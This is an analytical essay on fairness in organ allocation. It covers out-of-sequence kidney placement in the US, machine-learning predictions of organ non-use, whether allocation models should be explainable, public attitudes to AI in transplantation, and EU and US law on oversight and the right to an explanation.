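In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) used these refusals to predict which kidneys would go unused. They trained research models on 19,695 donors and tested them on 6,090 later ones. A random forest that used only the donor's medical history had an AUC of 0.87. Adding the refusals received by the time surgeons clamped the donor's blood vessels raised the AUC to 0.90. A model that used biopsy results available three hours later, instead of refusals, reached 0.88. One of the most informative inputs was the number of hospitals that had declined for more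 than five patients at once.

Models can make similar predictions for hearts, as the one in Anagnostides and colleagues' simulator does. A coordinator who knew that a heart or kidney was likely to be refused many times could prepare early. A surgeon might also want to see whether other hospitals would accept the organ, but this use is riskier because the model was trained on what hospitals did, not on whether the organ would have helped the patient.

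In a hypothetical example, hospitals accept a type of kidney 40% of the time, although it would benefit most of the patients they could give it to. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 40% acceptance. If a quarter of the teams that would have accepted the kidney decline it because of that low figure, acceptance falls to 30%. The next model, trained on the new records, predicts 30%, and the same response lowers acceptance to 22.5%. Acceptance falls even though each model accurately described past practice and the quality of the kidneys did not change.

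Something like this may already happen without a prediction. Yu and colleagues note that default offer filters reflect each hospital's past acceptance practice. Once a filter blocks a type of kidney, the hospital no longer sees offers that might have led it to accept that type. Yu and colleagues also found many refusals that gave the donor as the reason even though another hospital had accepted the same donor's other kidney in the normal order, so a refusal does not reliably show that an organ is bad.

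Guan and colleagues accept that refusals may contain human bias, but reply that clinical data do too, and that refusals often reflect real concerns, such as infection, that the standard donor index misses. This is a good defence of using refusals to predict whether a kidney will go unused, but not of using them to advise a surgeon, who needs to know how long the patient would probably live with this organ and without it.

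### Leaving the ranked order

In spring 2024, a kidney became available that matched Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who had spent nearly a decade on the waiting list. He ranked first, but the kidney went to a middle-aged man 3,557 places below him, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025).

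Such departures used to be rare. According to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*, procurement organisations allocated about one in 45 transplanted organs out of sequence in 2018 and nearly one in five in 2024. For kidneys alone, Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities in the United States*, count 340 out-of-sequence transplants in 2020 (2.3% of transplants from deceased donors) and 2,931 in 2023 (15.8%). Yu and colleagues count 4,595 in 2024 (22.6%).

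Procurement organisations have strong reasons to act this way. The federal rating that determines whether they keep their certification depends partly on how many organs are transplanted. A 2021 change in the kidney rules also increased the number of hospitals staff must deal with. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher quoted in Glasgow (2025), *Designing a Better Allocation System for ‘Out of Sequence’ Deceased Donor Organs*, says that staff are trying to place a kidney that they fear nobody will use.

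If that is the reason for the departures, the share of kidneys used should rise as departures increase. Mohan and colleagues found no such improvement, and 41% of the departures involved kidneys with a donor index under 50%, the better half of the scale. These findings count against that reason but don't rule it out, because if donors were becoming older and sicker, the share of kidneys used might have fallen further without the departures.

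For a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues identified 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, their quality should usually have been similar.

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the recipient on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
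| Median distance travelled | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Only 14% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just taken the first, although a coordinator worried about wasting the second kidney might be expected to call that hospital. As a group, the second kidneys travelled further and spent longer on ice. Patients and transplanted kidneys survived about equally well on both routes, so the hospitals' freedom to choose recipients brought no measurable gain in survival.

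The comparison has two weaknesses. The records do not show whether only one kidney of a pair was damaged, and 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant. The study also includes only transplanted kidneys, so it leaves out donors whose second kidney staff tried and failed to rescue.

The best evidence in favour of the departures comes from Guan and colleagues. At the time of clamping, their model gave an average risk of non-use of 22% for donors whose kidneys were all placed in sequence, 40% for donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and 72% for donors whose kidneys went unused. The pattern held among donors with similar index scores, so staff were, on average, choosing kidneys that were harder to place. The 40% may be too low, because the model was trained on records that count a kidney as used even when it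 would have gone unused without a departure.

Procurement organisations therefore seem to rescue some kidneys by placing them out of sequence, but they also seem to do this with many kidneys that a ranked patient would have accepted. Nobody can say how many belong in each group, or how often attempts at rescue succeed, because the national data do not record whether staff tried to place the unused kidneys out of sequence.

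### Who receives these kidneys

Some differences between recipients are an almost automatic result of departing from the list's order. The kidney ranking depends heavily on waiting time, so a patient at position 462 will usually have waited less than one at position 9. Differences in insurance and education are harder to explain, because neither is part of the ranking. They could arise without deliberate favouritism, although the effect on the skipped patients is the same either way. People with private insurance may reach a specialist sooner and join the list before they need dialysis, and a team that must fill a slot overnight may choose someone healthy who can arrive quickly.

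A 2025 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, co-authored by Schold, also found that recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were more likely to have private insurance and to have had no dialysis. Accounts of race are less consistent. Glasgow reports that recipients in that study tended not to be White, while *Health Equity*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, mentions Hispanic ethnicity. In the paired kidneys, White and Asian patients received a larger share of the out-of-sequence kidneys, Black patients received a smaller share, and the share of Hispanic patients hardly differed. The comparisons used different groups, so no single statement about race covers all these results.

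When a procurement organisation sends a hospital a kidney out of sequence, the hospital also has discretion, because it can give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank. The Times found more than a dozen hospitals with private "hot lists" of preferred candidates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*. Mohan and colleagues report that a small number of centres performed a third of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. A patient's chance of receiving one of these kidneys therefore depends on being at one of those centres and on a choice that nobody outside the centre sees.

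The Times also found that, over five years, more than 1,200 people died after being skipped near the top of a list. All of them lost the chance of an organ offer, but some of their doctors would have declined it, so the figure is not a count of deaths caused by departures.

### The audit and the government's response

For years the check on departures was weak. According to Becker's summary of the investigation, the network's oversight committee closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, often on the grounds that the organ would otherwise have been wasted. That claim is hard to refute for a single kidney, and only a comparison across many kidneys can show whether a procurement organisation is using the excuse too often.

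Such comparisons depend on the codes that staff enter. The OPTN identifies departures by five bypass codes, one of which is "other". Yu and colleagues searched the notes attached to that code and found over a million bypassed offers whose notes described an expedited or open offer. They counted 3,489 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2023, while Mohan and colleagues counted 2,931. The search of the notes probably explains much of the difference. Yu and colleagues also describe a practice that cannot be detected from the codes, in which a procurement organisation makes an open offer and the hospital enters ordinary refusals for everyone ranked above the patient it chooses.

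On 21 February 2025, after seeing a summary of the Times' findings, HRSA directed the network to write a plan for correcting its allocation policy and another for making its members comply. The OPTN (2025) replied on 31 March, and HRSA (2025) issued further instructions on 30 May. In August the health department announced a public dashboard, which showed an out-of-sequence allocation rate of 15.2% for June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to 9%. The Lung Transplant Foundation argues that the problem has largely resolved itself for lungs.

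The fall is probably at least partly real, since procurement organisations knew that officials were watching. But an organisation can also lower its figure by recording refusals instead of bypass codes, and the dashboard would look the same either way. At its January 2026 meeting, the board considered a draft definition under which a valid offer must go through the network's own systems, name a specific donor and candidate, and carry a time stamp (OPTN, 2026). This would make disguised departures much easier to find. In April, the chair of the working group told the board that implementing the new policies would depend heavily on the computer systems (OPTN, 2026).

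However, federal policy still encourages organisations to place more organs. In early 2026 the Medicare agency proposed rules to increase the use of organs from older or sicker donors, which are often the hardest to place. The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare's latest proposal* reports that the proposal would make procurement organisations track these organs, and that officials did not answer when asked about similar requirements for transplant centres. An organisation that is under pressure to place these organs, and under scrutiny for leaving the list, needs an authorised faster way to place them.

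### When the advice comes from a model

If a model such as the Arbitrator advised on departures, its users would have to recognise its mistakes. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests this is difficult. When their model was likely to mislead, clinicians who saw its predictions made about a fifth fewer correct decisions than they would have made without them. A person who could have caught an error may therefore miss it after seeing the model's wrong answer.

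The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. A simple formula covers both. If the model is right in a share a of cases, and reviewers are right in a share R of cases when its advice is right and W when it is wrong, then

reviewers' accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W.

Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time without advice, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The model then improves their accuracy only if it is right in more than 57% of cases. If reviewers always follow the model's advice, their accuracy equals the model's, so the review doesn't improve it. Reviewers who ignore the advice stay at 70%, however accurate the model is.

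A hospital cannot tell which kind of reviewers it has if it records only how often staff agree with a model. It needs to measure R and W separately, for example by showing staff past cases with some deliberately wrong predictions. Many allocation decisions have no confirmed right answer, but a hospital or procurement organisation could at least test its staff on kidneys whose first hundred offers are already on record.

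Interviews cannot replace such tests. *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (2024) explores the views of 23 health professionals, including doctors, nurses and administrators. *Evaluating accountability transparency and bias in AI assisted healthcare decision making* draws on interviews and focus groups with 40 people in one English NHS trust. They reported gains in diagnostic efficiency and resource allocation but raised the question of accountability. Studies like these can identify what staff value and fear, but they are a poor guide to over-reliance because people who trust a model too much are unlikely to notice it.

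### When review protects patients

A review has to finish before the organ is gone. For hearts, the boards could make this practical by first sorting requests with the US-CRS, as Ahn and colleagues suggest. A request could take effect at once if the patient's score was 40 or more, while the board would decide the others before they took effect. In Fatma and colleagues' sample, this rule would have held about a third of Status 1 exceptions and two-fifths of Status 2 exceptions for review. But the score has an AUC of only 0.68 among excepted patients in these statuses, and some patients need an exception for reasons it does not measure, such as antibodies that rule out most donors. A low score should therefore lead to a quick review, not an automatic refusal.

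Reviewers also need information from a source other than the requester. A heart board reads an argument written by the hospital that wants the heart. Laboratory results straight from the patient's record would let the board check that argument. National boards may also help, because their members see requests from across the country and can apply one standard. Ahn and colleagues report that hospitals differed less in their use of top-status exceptions for children after a national board took over those reviews.

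Reasons for departing from the allocation sequence are useful only if staff record them at the time, in a form that others can compare. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) studied such departures at the University of Wisconsin in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, but they had no standardised data on why the kidneys had left the sequence. To collect this information, a coordinator could choose from a short list of reasons and enter the number of refusals and the hours in cold storage. Auditors could then check a random sample, including failed attempts and refusals that looked routine, and compare the patients who received organs with those who were skipped.

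Discretion is most likely to produce unequal treatment when a hospital can choose the recipient privately and in a hurry. The OPTN's board has discussed an expedited pathway that would remove that choice while keeping the process fast. Once a kidney entered the pathway, several hospitals would assess it at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. Hospitals could still decline kidneys on their patients' behalf, so the pathway would work better if they had to tell those patients which offers they had declined.

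## Transparency, explanation and appeal

Irene, the hypothetical lung patient, ranked 0.61 points below Paul, so the lungs went to him. Patients seldom hear about such decisions, but suppose her doctor tells her. She might ask how the ranking works, whether it is accurate for people like her, or why she herself did not get the lungs. Each question needs different information, and a transplant network can publish a great deal without answering the last one.

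### What each disclosure tells a patient

| Disclosure | What Irene learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its weights | Urgency and survival after transplant can each earn 23.61 points, and being close to the donor can earn 15 | Why distance counts for so much |
| The reasons for the weights | The board raised the weight on distance to make the ranking easier to follow | Whether the predictions about her are right |
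| The models' accuracy by group | Whether patients like her live as long as the models predict | Whether she is typical of her group |
| Her own score | She has 32.10 points: 6.83 for urgency, 15.52 for survival and 9.75 for distance | How close she came |
| The comparison with Paul | She led by 6.07 points on urgency, but trailed by 3.23 on survival and 3.45 on distance | Whether these trade-offs are fair |

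The model's accuracy for Irene's disease group could affect her rank. Suppose it predicts that patients with her lung disease will live 130 days on average without a transplant, but they live 115. With 115 days, Irene would earn 7.94 points for urgency instead of 6.83 and would rank above Paul. She could not discover this error from her own records, so the network would have to publish predicted and actual survival for each group.

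Seeing her own score lets her check the facts behind it. One wrongly entered test result could have decided the outcome, because about 47 more days of predicted survival after transplant would have closed the gap.

Only the comparison with Paul explains why he came first, and it is the hardest item to disclose because it contains facts about his health. A hospital could give Irene the differences in points without naming him, though in a small community she might still work out who he is. If she had ranked 40th, a list of 39 comparisons would be little use to her. Telling her what would have changed the result would be more helpful. In her case, that is an expected survival without a transplant of less than about 121 days. Detailed disclosure also shows hospitals which inputs earn points, which makes the system easier to game.

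### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Irene's hospital can break down her score because the lung score is a formula. Some machine-learning models are opaque, meaning nobody, including the developers, can follow how the inputs produced a particular output. Researchers have built such models to match livers with recipients, and people disagree about whether anyone should use them to allocate organs.

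The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work, because experience showed that the drugs were effective. London thinks that if a model's accuracy has been tested, requiring an explanation adds little and may lead developers to choose a less accurate model, which would harm patients. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument and then disputes it.

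Medical history gives this argument some support, because plausible explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors can make the same mistake by trusting a readable model because its factors sound sensible.

The argument is weaker for allocation. London's standard is verified accuracy, but nobody can fully verify a prediction of benefit, because the records never show benefit directly. A model can also be accurate about the wrong thing. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that gave its last beds to the patients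 with the highest predicted risk would have withheld the care that kept asthmatic patients alive. The hospital should have tested the model for that use, as a defender of London can point out, but developers first have to notice the problem, and in this case a more readable model helped them do so.

The comparison with aspirin also leaves out the patient who is denied treatment. Someone who takes aspirin without an explanation of how it works still gets the benefit and can stop taking it. Irene gets no benefit from an accurate prediction when it means the lungs go to Paul. Before she fell ill, she may have had good reason to want the system that saves the most people, but she can still ask whether it treated her case correctly.

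Rueda and colleagues base their reply on this difference. They accept that accuracy is central if justice means good results, since it helps each organ do the most good. But they argue that justice also requires a fair procedure, and that opacity threatens transparency, the avoidance of bias, and accountability when something goes wrong. A patient who may die because somebody else received the organ is entitled to ask why.

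Their main example is the use of neural networks to match donor livers to patients. Developers can leave out a patient's occupation, ethnicity and place of residence, but a combination of clinical variables may carry the same information. An analyst can see how much weight each variable has in a linear score, but nobody can say how much the hidden information affected a ranking produced by the neural networks they discuss.

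This is a real danger, but explanation is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding bias. People could read Stanford's vaccine formula and the SOFA score without noticing which groups they disadvantaged. Even if a model is opaque, an auditor can compare predicted deaths with actual ones, as Miller and colleagues did for SOFA. A hospital can also correct a wrong blood test and run the model again. But patients cannot challenge the reasoning of an opaque model. Irene knows that her distance from the donor lowered her score by 3.45 points, so she can argue that it should count for less.

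I think accountability is the strongest part of the reply. A committee that chooses a weight can defend it or change it. When the weight is only implicit in a neural network, the people who adopted the model can defend its overall results but not how it treated a particular patient.

Keeping a model readable may also sacrifice little accuracy. Rueda and colleagues point out that accuracy and explainability do not always conflict, and cite medical imaging models that did well on both. The US heart score and the Arbitrator's readable rules also suggest that the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models can be small. If the gap were large, London's argument would be much harder to reject, because patients would die when a less accurate model was chosen for being explainable.

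Even Rueda and colleagues do not rule out opaque models. They would be more willing to accept one that only sets the order of treatment, if every patient will eventually be treated. Few organ lists meet this condition, and patients can die while waiting. Rueda and colleagues also want a person or institution to make the final decision, and say the institution must explain why it adopted the model, how it guarded against bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. Irene would then know the reasons for using the system, but not why she ranked below Paul.

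### Explaining a prediction and auditing a ranking

Developers often try to make an opaque model more acceptable by adding a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Primc warns that such tools can help explain individual predictions without revealing the logic that ranks one patient above another.

In a hypothetical case, a model predicts the risk of death within 90 days for two liver patients, and a tool breaks down each prediction in percentage points.

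| | Hana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Average patient's risk | 20 | 20 |
| Effect of bilirubin | +9 | +4 |
| Effect of kidney function | +4 | +1 |
| Effect of age | −3 | −1 |
| Predicted risk | 30% | 24% |

Luis gets the liver, although both patients' predictions have been explained. The ranking rule may also count survival after surgery, or Luis may have an exception. Hana's team may have declined the organ, or the procurement organisation may have departed from the ranked order. An explanation of Hana's 30% risk does not show which of these happened.

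To audit the ranking, an investigator needs a record of every candidate on the match run, the data used for each, the version of the rule or model, and every later offer, refusal and bypass. The investigator can rerun the rule to check that it produces the same order, then change one input at a time to see whose rank changes. Comparing results across thousands of match runs would show whether some groups consistently do worse than their medical condition can explain. The American network already keeps much of this information, but vague bypass codes and refusals that disguise a departure from the list make it hard to check what happened after the ranking.

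Primc's distinction is right, but it weakens one argument for readable models. An investigator could run all these checks on an opaque model if the organisation had kept the exact version it used. The need for an audit therefore cannot by itself justify the loss of accuracy that Primc would accept at the allocation stage. The better justification is that patients are owed reasons they can dispute.

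*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that tools for explaining opaque models only approximate the models' reasoning, but argues that these approximations can still make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. This is plausible when a doctor is deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, but less reassuring when 0.61 points separate two patients, because an explanation that is off by one point could give the wrong reason for their order.

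One compromise would be to use an opaque model only to predict survival, then put its prediction into a public formula with public weights. Irene could then see how many points she had lost because of the prediction, although not why the model had made it. The moral choices would remain open to challenge, but only if the prediction did not already contain one, such as an arbitrary time horizon.

### Four conditions for legitimate rationing

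In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when a health insurer could legitimately refuse to pay for a treatment. They thought reasonable people would keep disagreeing about the right principles, so they looked for a process whose results the losers could still accept as fair. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. The decision and its reasons must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the organisation must be able to revise it in light of new evidence. Someone must enforce these three conditions.

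Rueda and colleagues suggest applying this approach to AI. It can also be applied to the American lung score, where the results are mixed.

The lung score does well on publicity. The OPTN publishes the weights, the formulas and summaries of the meetings at which members argued about them, so an outsider can see that most of the lung committee preferred to leave the weight on distance unchanged before the board raised it. The treatment of individual patients remains private, including the offers that their own teams decline.

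Most of the score's components also seem relevant. Few people would deny that urgency, survival and a hard-to-match blood type are reasons for priority. Distance is relevant because donor lungs deteriorate and a system wastes lungs it cannot place. But the condition does not determine how much each reason should count. Someone who wants distance to have a weight of 10 and someone who wants 15 both have relevant reasons, and Irene's place depends on which weight is chosen.

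The OPTN showed that it can revise the score when it corrected the blood-type scale six months after launch. The 2026 change in weights was less satisfactory because the public could comment only after the board had adopted it. Daniels and Sabin's condition allows for later revision, so the comments could still make a difference before the emergency measure expires in May 2027. Individual appeals are weaker. A hospital can ask for an exception on a patient's behalf, but the hospital has to agree that the score is wrong. The exception process also doesn't help a patient whose complaint is about the hospital.

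Enforcement has been the weakest part, because for years the network's oversight committee closed almost all cases of departures from the list without action. A published rule gives patients little protection if staff can depart from it without giving a reason that somebody checks. Federal scrutiny has since improved compliance, which suggests that the problem was more with supervision than with the score itself.

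An opaque model could satisfy the publicity condition if its owner explained what it predicted, why it was chosen and how well it worked. It would be harder to show that the model met the relevance condition, because the public would have to trust that it used only acceptable facts, or rely on audits that compared its results between groups.

### What the public wants

If people refused to donate organs because a computer allocated them, even an accurate system could lead to deaths. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) tested this concern with an online survey of British adults in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* They recruited 200 people through a research platform and excluded 28 who failed attention checks, leaving 172.

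| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI acceptable in medicine generally? | 84.3% said yes |
| Is AI acceptable in liver allocation? | 69.2% said yes |
| Would its use make you less likely to donate your organs? | 72.7% disagreed, 16.8% were neutral and 10.5% agreed |
| Would AI be less biased than humans? | 82.0% thought so |
| Would AI be more consistent than humans? | 89% thought so |
| Would AI be less likely to consider the nuances of a case? | 73.3% thought so |
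| Would AI dehumanise healthcare? | 61.6% thought so |
| Should a transplant committee be able to override AI? | 87.2% agreed |

Participants also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy received the most on average, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. When asked how AI should be designed, 40.7% preferred that it learn from past human decisions, 34.9% preferred that it be programmed with specific objectives, and the rest were neutral.

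The ranking of qualities appears to support London's position and is consistent with earlier work. Rueda and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to choose accuracy when the two conflicted in the allocation of scarce treatments. They also cite citizens' juries in which most jurors put accuracy first for kidney transplants but explanation first in criminal justice.

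These results weaken the claim that the public would reject an opaque but accurate system. They do not show that explanation is unnecessary, because participants were judging a hypothetical system and none of them was being told that someone else would get the liver. A committee can also hardly know when to override a model if it cannot tell which factors the model used, so the 87.2% may want more explanation than the ranking suggests.

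The finding on donation is also only partly reassuring. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues warn that a 10% fall in donation would be a serious loss. Stated intentions may not predict behaviour, and some of those respondents might not have donated anyway, but a small online sample cannot rule out a harmful effect.

The public may support using predictions that patients would find difficult to contest. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a survey in which 78.6% of respondents wanted to give priority to liver patients with better predicted adherence to medication, and 76.5% to those with lower predicted alcohol use. It is much harder for a patient to show that a prediction of future drinking is wrong than to show that a blood test is wrong, particularly if the patient may die before the prediction can be checked. An appeal would need to let the patient dispute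 the evidence behind the prediction and offer other evidence, such as a treatment record.

In a later French survey, *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation*, Liaigre, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) received answers from 218 transplant recipients and 92 transplant professionals. Recipients gave AI an average rating of 5.8 out of 10. Matching donors with recipients was the use they requested most often, chosen by 58.1% of those who answered the question. The risks they mentioned most were errors and the dehumanisation of medicine.

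However, these recipients rated their knowledge of AI in transplantation at only 0.5 out of 10, and many people left questions unanswered. The patient group also included only people who had already received an organ. People still waiting, or whom hospitals had refused to list, might feel differently about how organs are matched. The European transplant society's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, cites British studies in which transplant recipients were open to AI but wanted clinicians to remain responsible for high-stakes decisions.

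### European law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The power to override is only a minimum, since reviewers may still follow bad advice.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask an organisation for a clear account of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the system is on the high-risk list, the decision significantly affects them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient could probably use this right to learn what part a model played in their ranking, but it does not clearly entitle them to a comparison with the person who received the organ.

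Organ allocation does not appear on the high-risk list by name, so its position depends on the system.

| System | Probable position | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Points formula written entirely by people | Probably not AI under the Act | Not applicable |
| AI that sorts emergency patients | On the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for healthcare | On the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
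| AI that ranks patients already on a transplant list | Unclear, because it sets priority and not eligibility | 2 December 2027, if listed |
| AI that is a medical device requiring outside assessment | High-risk through product law | 2 August 2028 |

Software that predicts a patient's survival to guide treatment could well be a medical device, while software that only sorts a list might not be, even though a mistake in it could be just as deadly. How a system comes to be classed as high-risk matters to patients because the right to an explanation covers systems on the high-risk list, but not those that are high-risk only as medical devices.

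Both dates are later than the EU originally planned because of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They chose fixed dates, so a further delay in the standards would not automatically extend the deadlines. Human oversight is among the postponed duties, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the postponed high-risk classification, so patients probably cannot use it before December 2027 either.

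Existing systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Legal 500 reports that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. The duties for medical devices may also be lighter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* describes a provisional agreement in May 2026 to limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already imposes similar ones, with the details left to later measures.

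EU data protection law may give patients a way to appeal. It generally gives people the right to have a human intervene, and to contest the result, when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might argue the same about a ranking that staff follow in order. However, transplant teams also use their own judgement, and national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards.

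### American law

American rules provide more clearly for public comment on policy than for explaining a decision to a patient. Federal transplant regulations require the OPTN's board to let members and other interested parties comment on proposed policies, and to consider their comments. Under the emergency procedure that the board used for lungs, people comment after the policy is adopted. Anyone can also write to the health secretary to criticise how the network operates. Irene could use either route to argue that distance should count for less, but neither would reopen the decision to give the lungs to Paul.

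A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI. It required organisations to start making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

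The rule does not ban such inputs. A hospital could defend the sex term in MELD 3.0 as a correction, but the race term in the old kidney equation would be much harder to defend. The rule fits a hospital's own tools better than the national match run, which the OPTN designs and hospitals must follow. The rule's duty to search for problems also focuses on tools that openly use a protected characteristic. A model that leaves out race but reconstructs it from other data could still discriminate unlawfully, and a hospital would not discover this by reading only the list of inputs.

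A patient who suspects discrimination can complain to the health department's Office for Civil Rights. But a persuasive complaint would usually need evidence of how the tool treats other people, which a single patient's score cannot provide.
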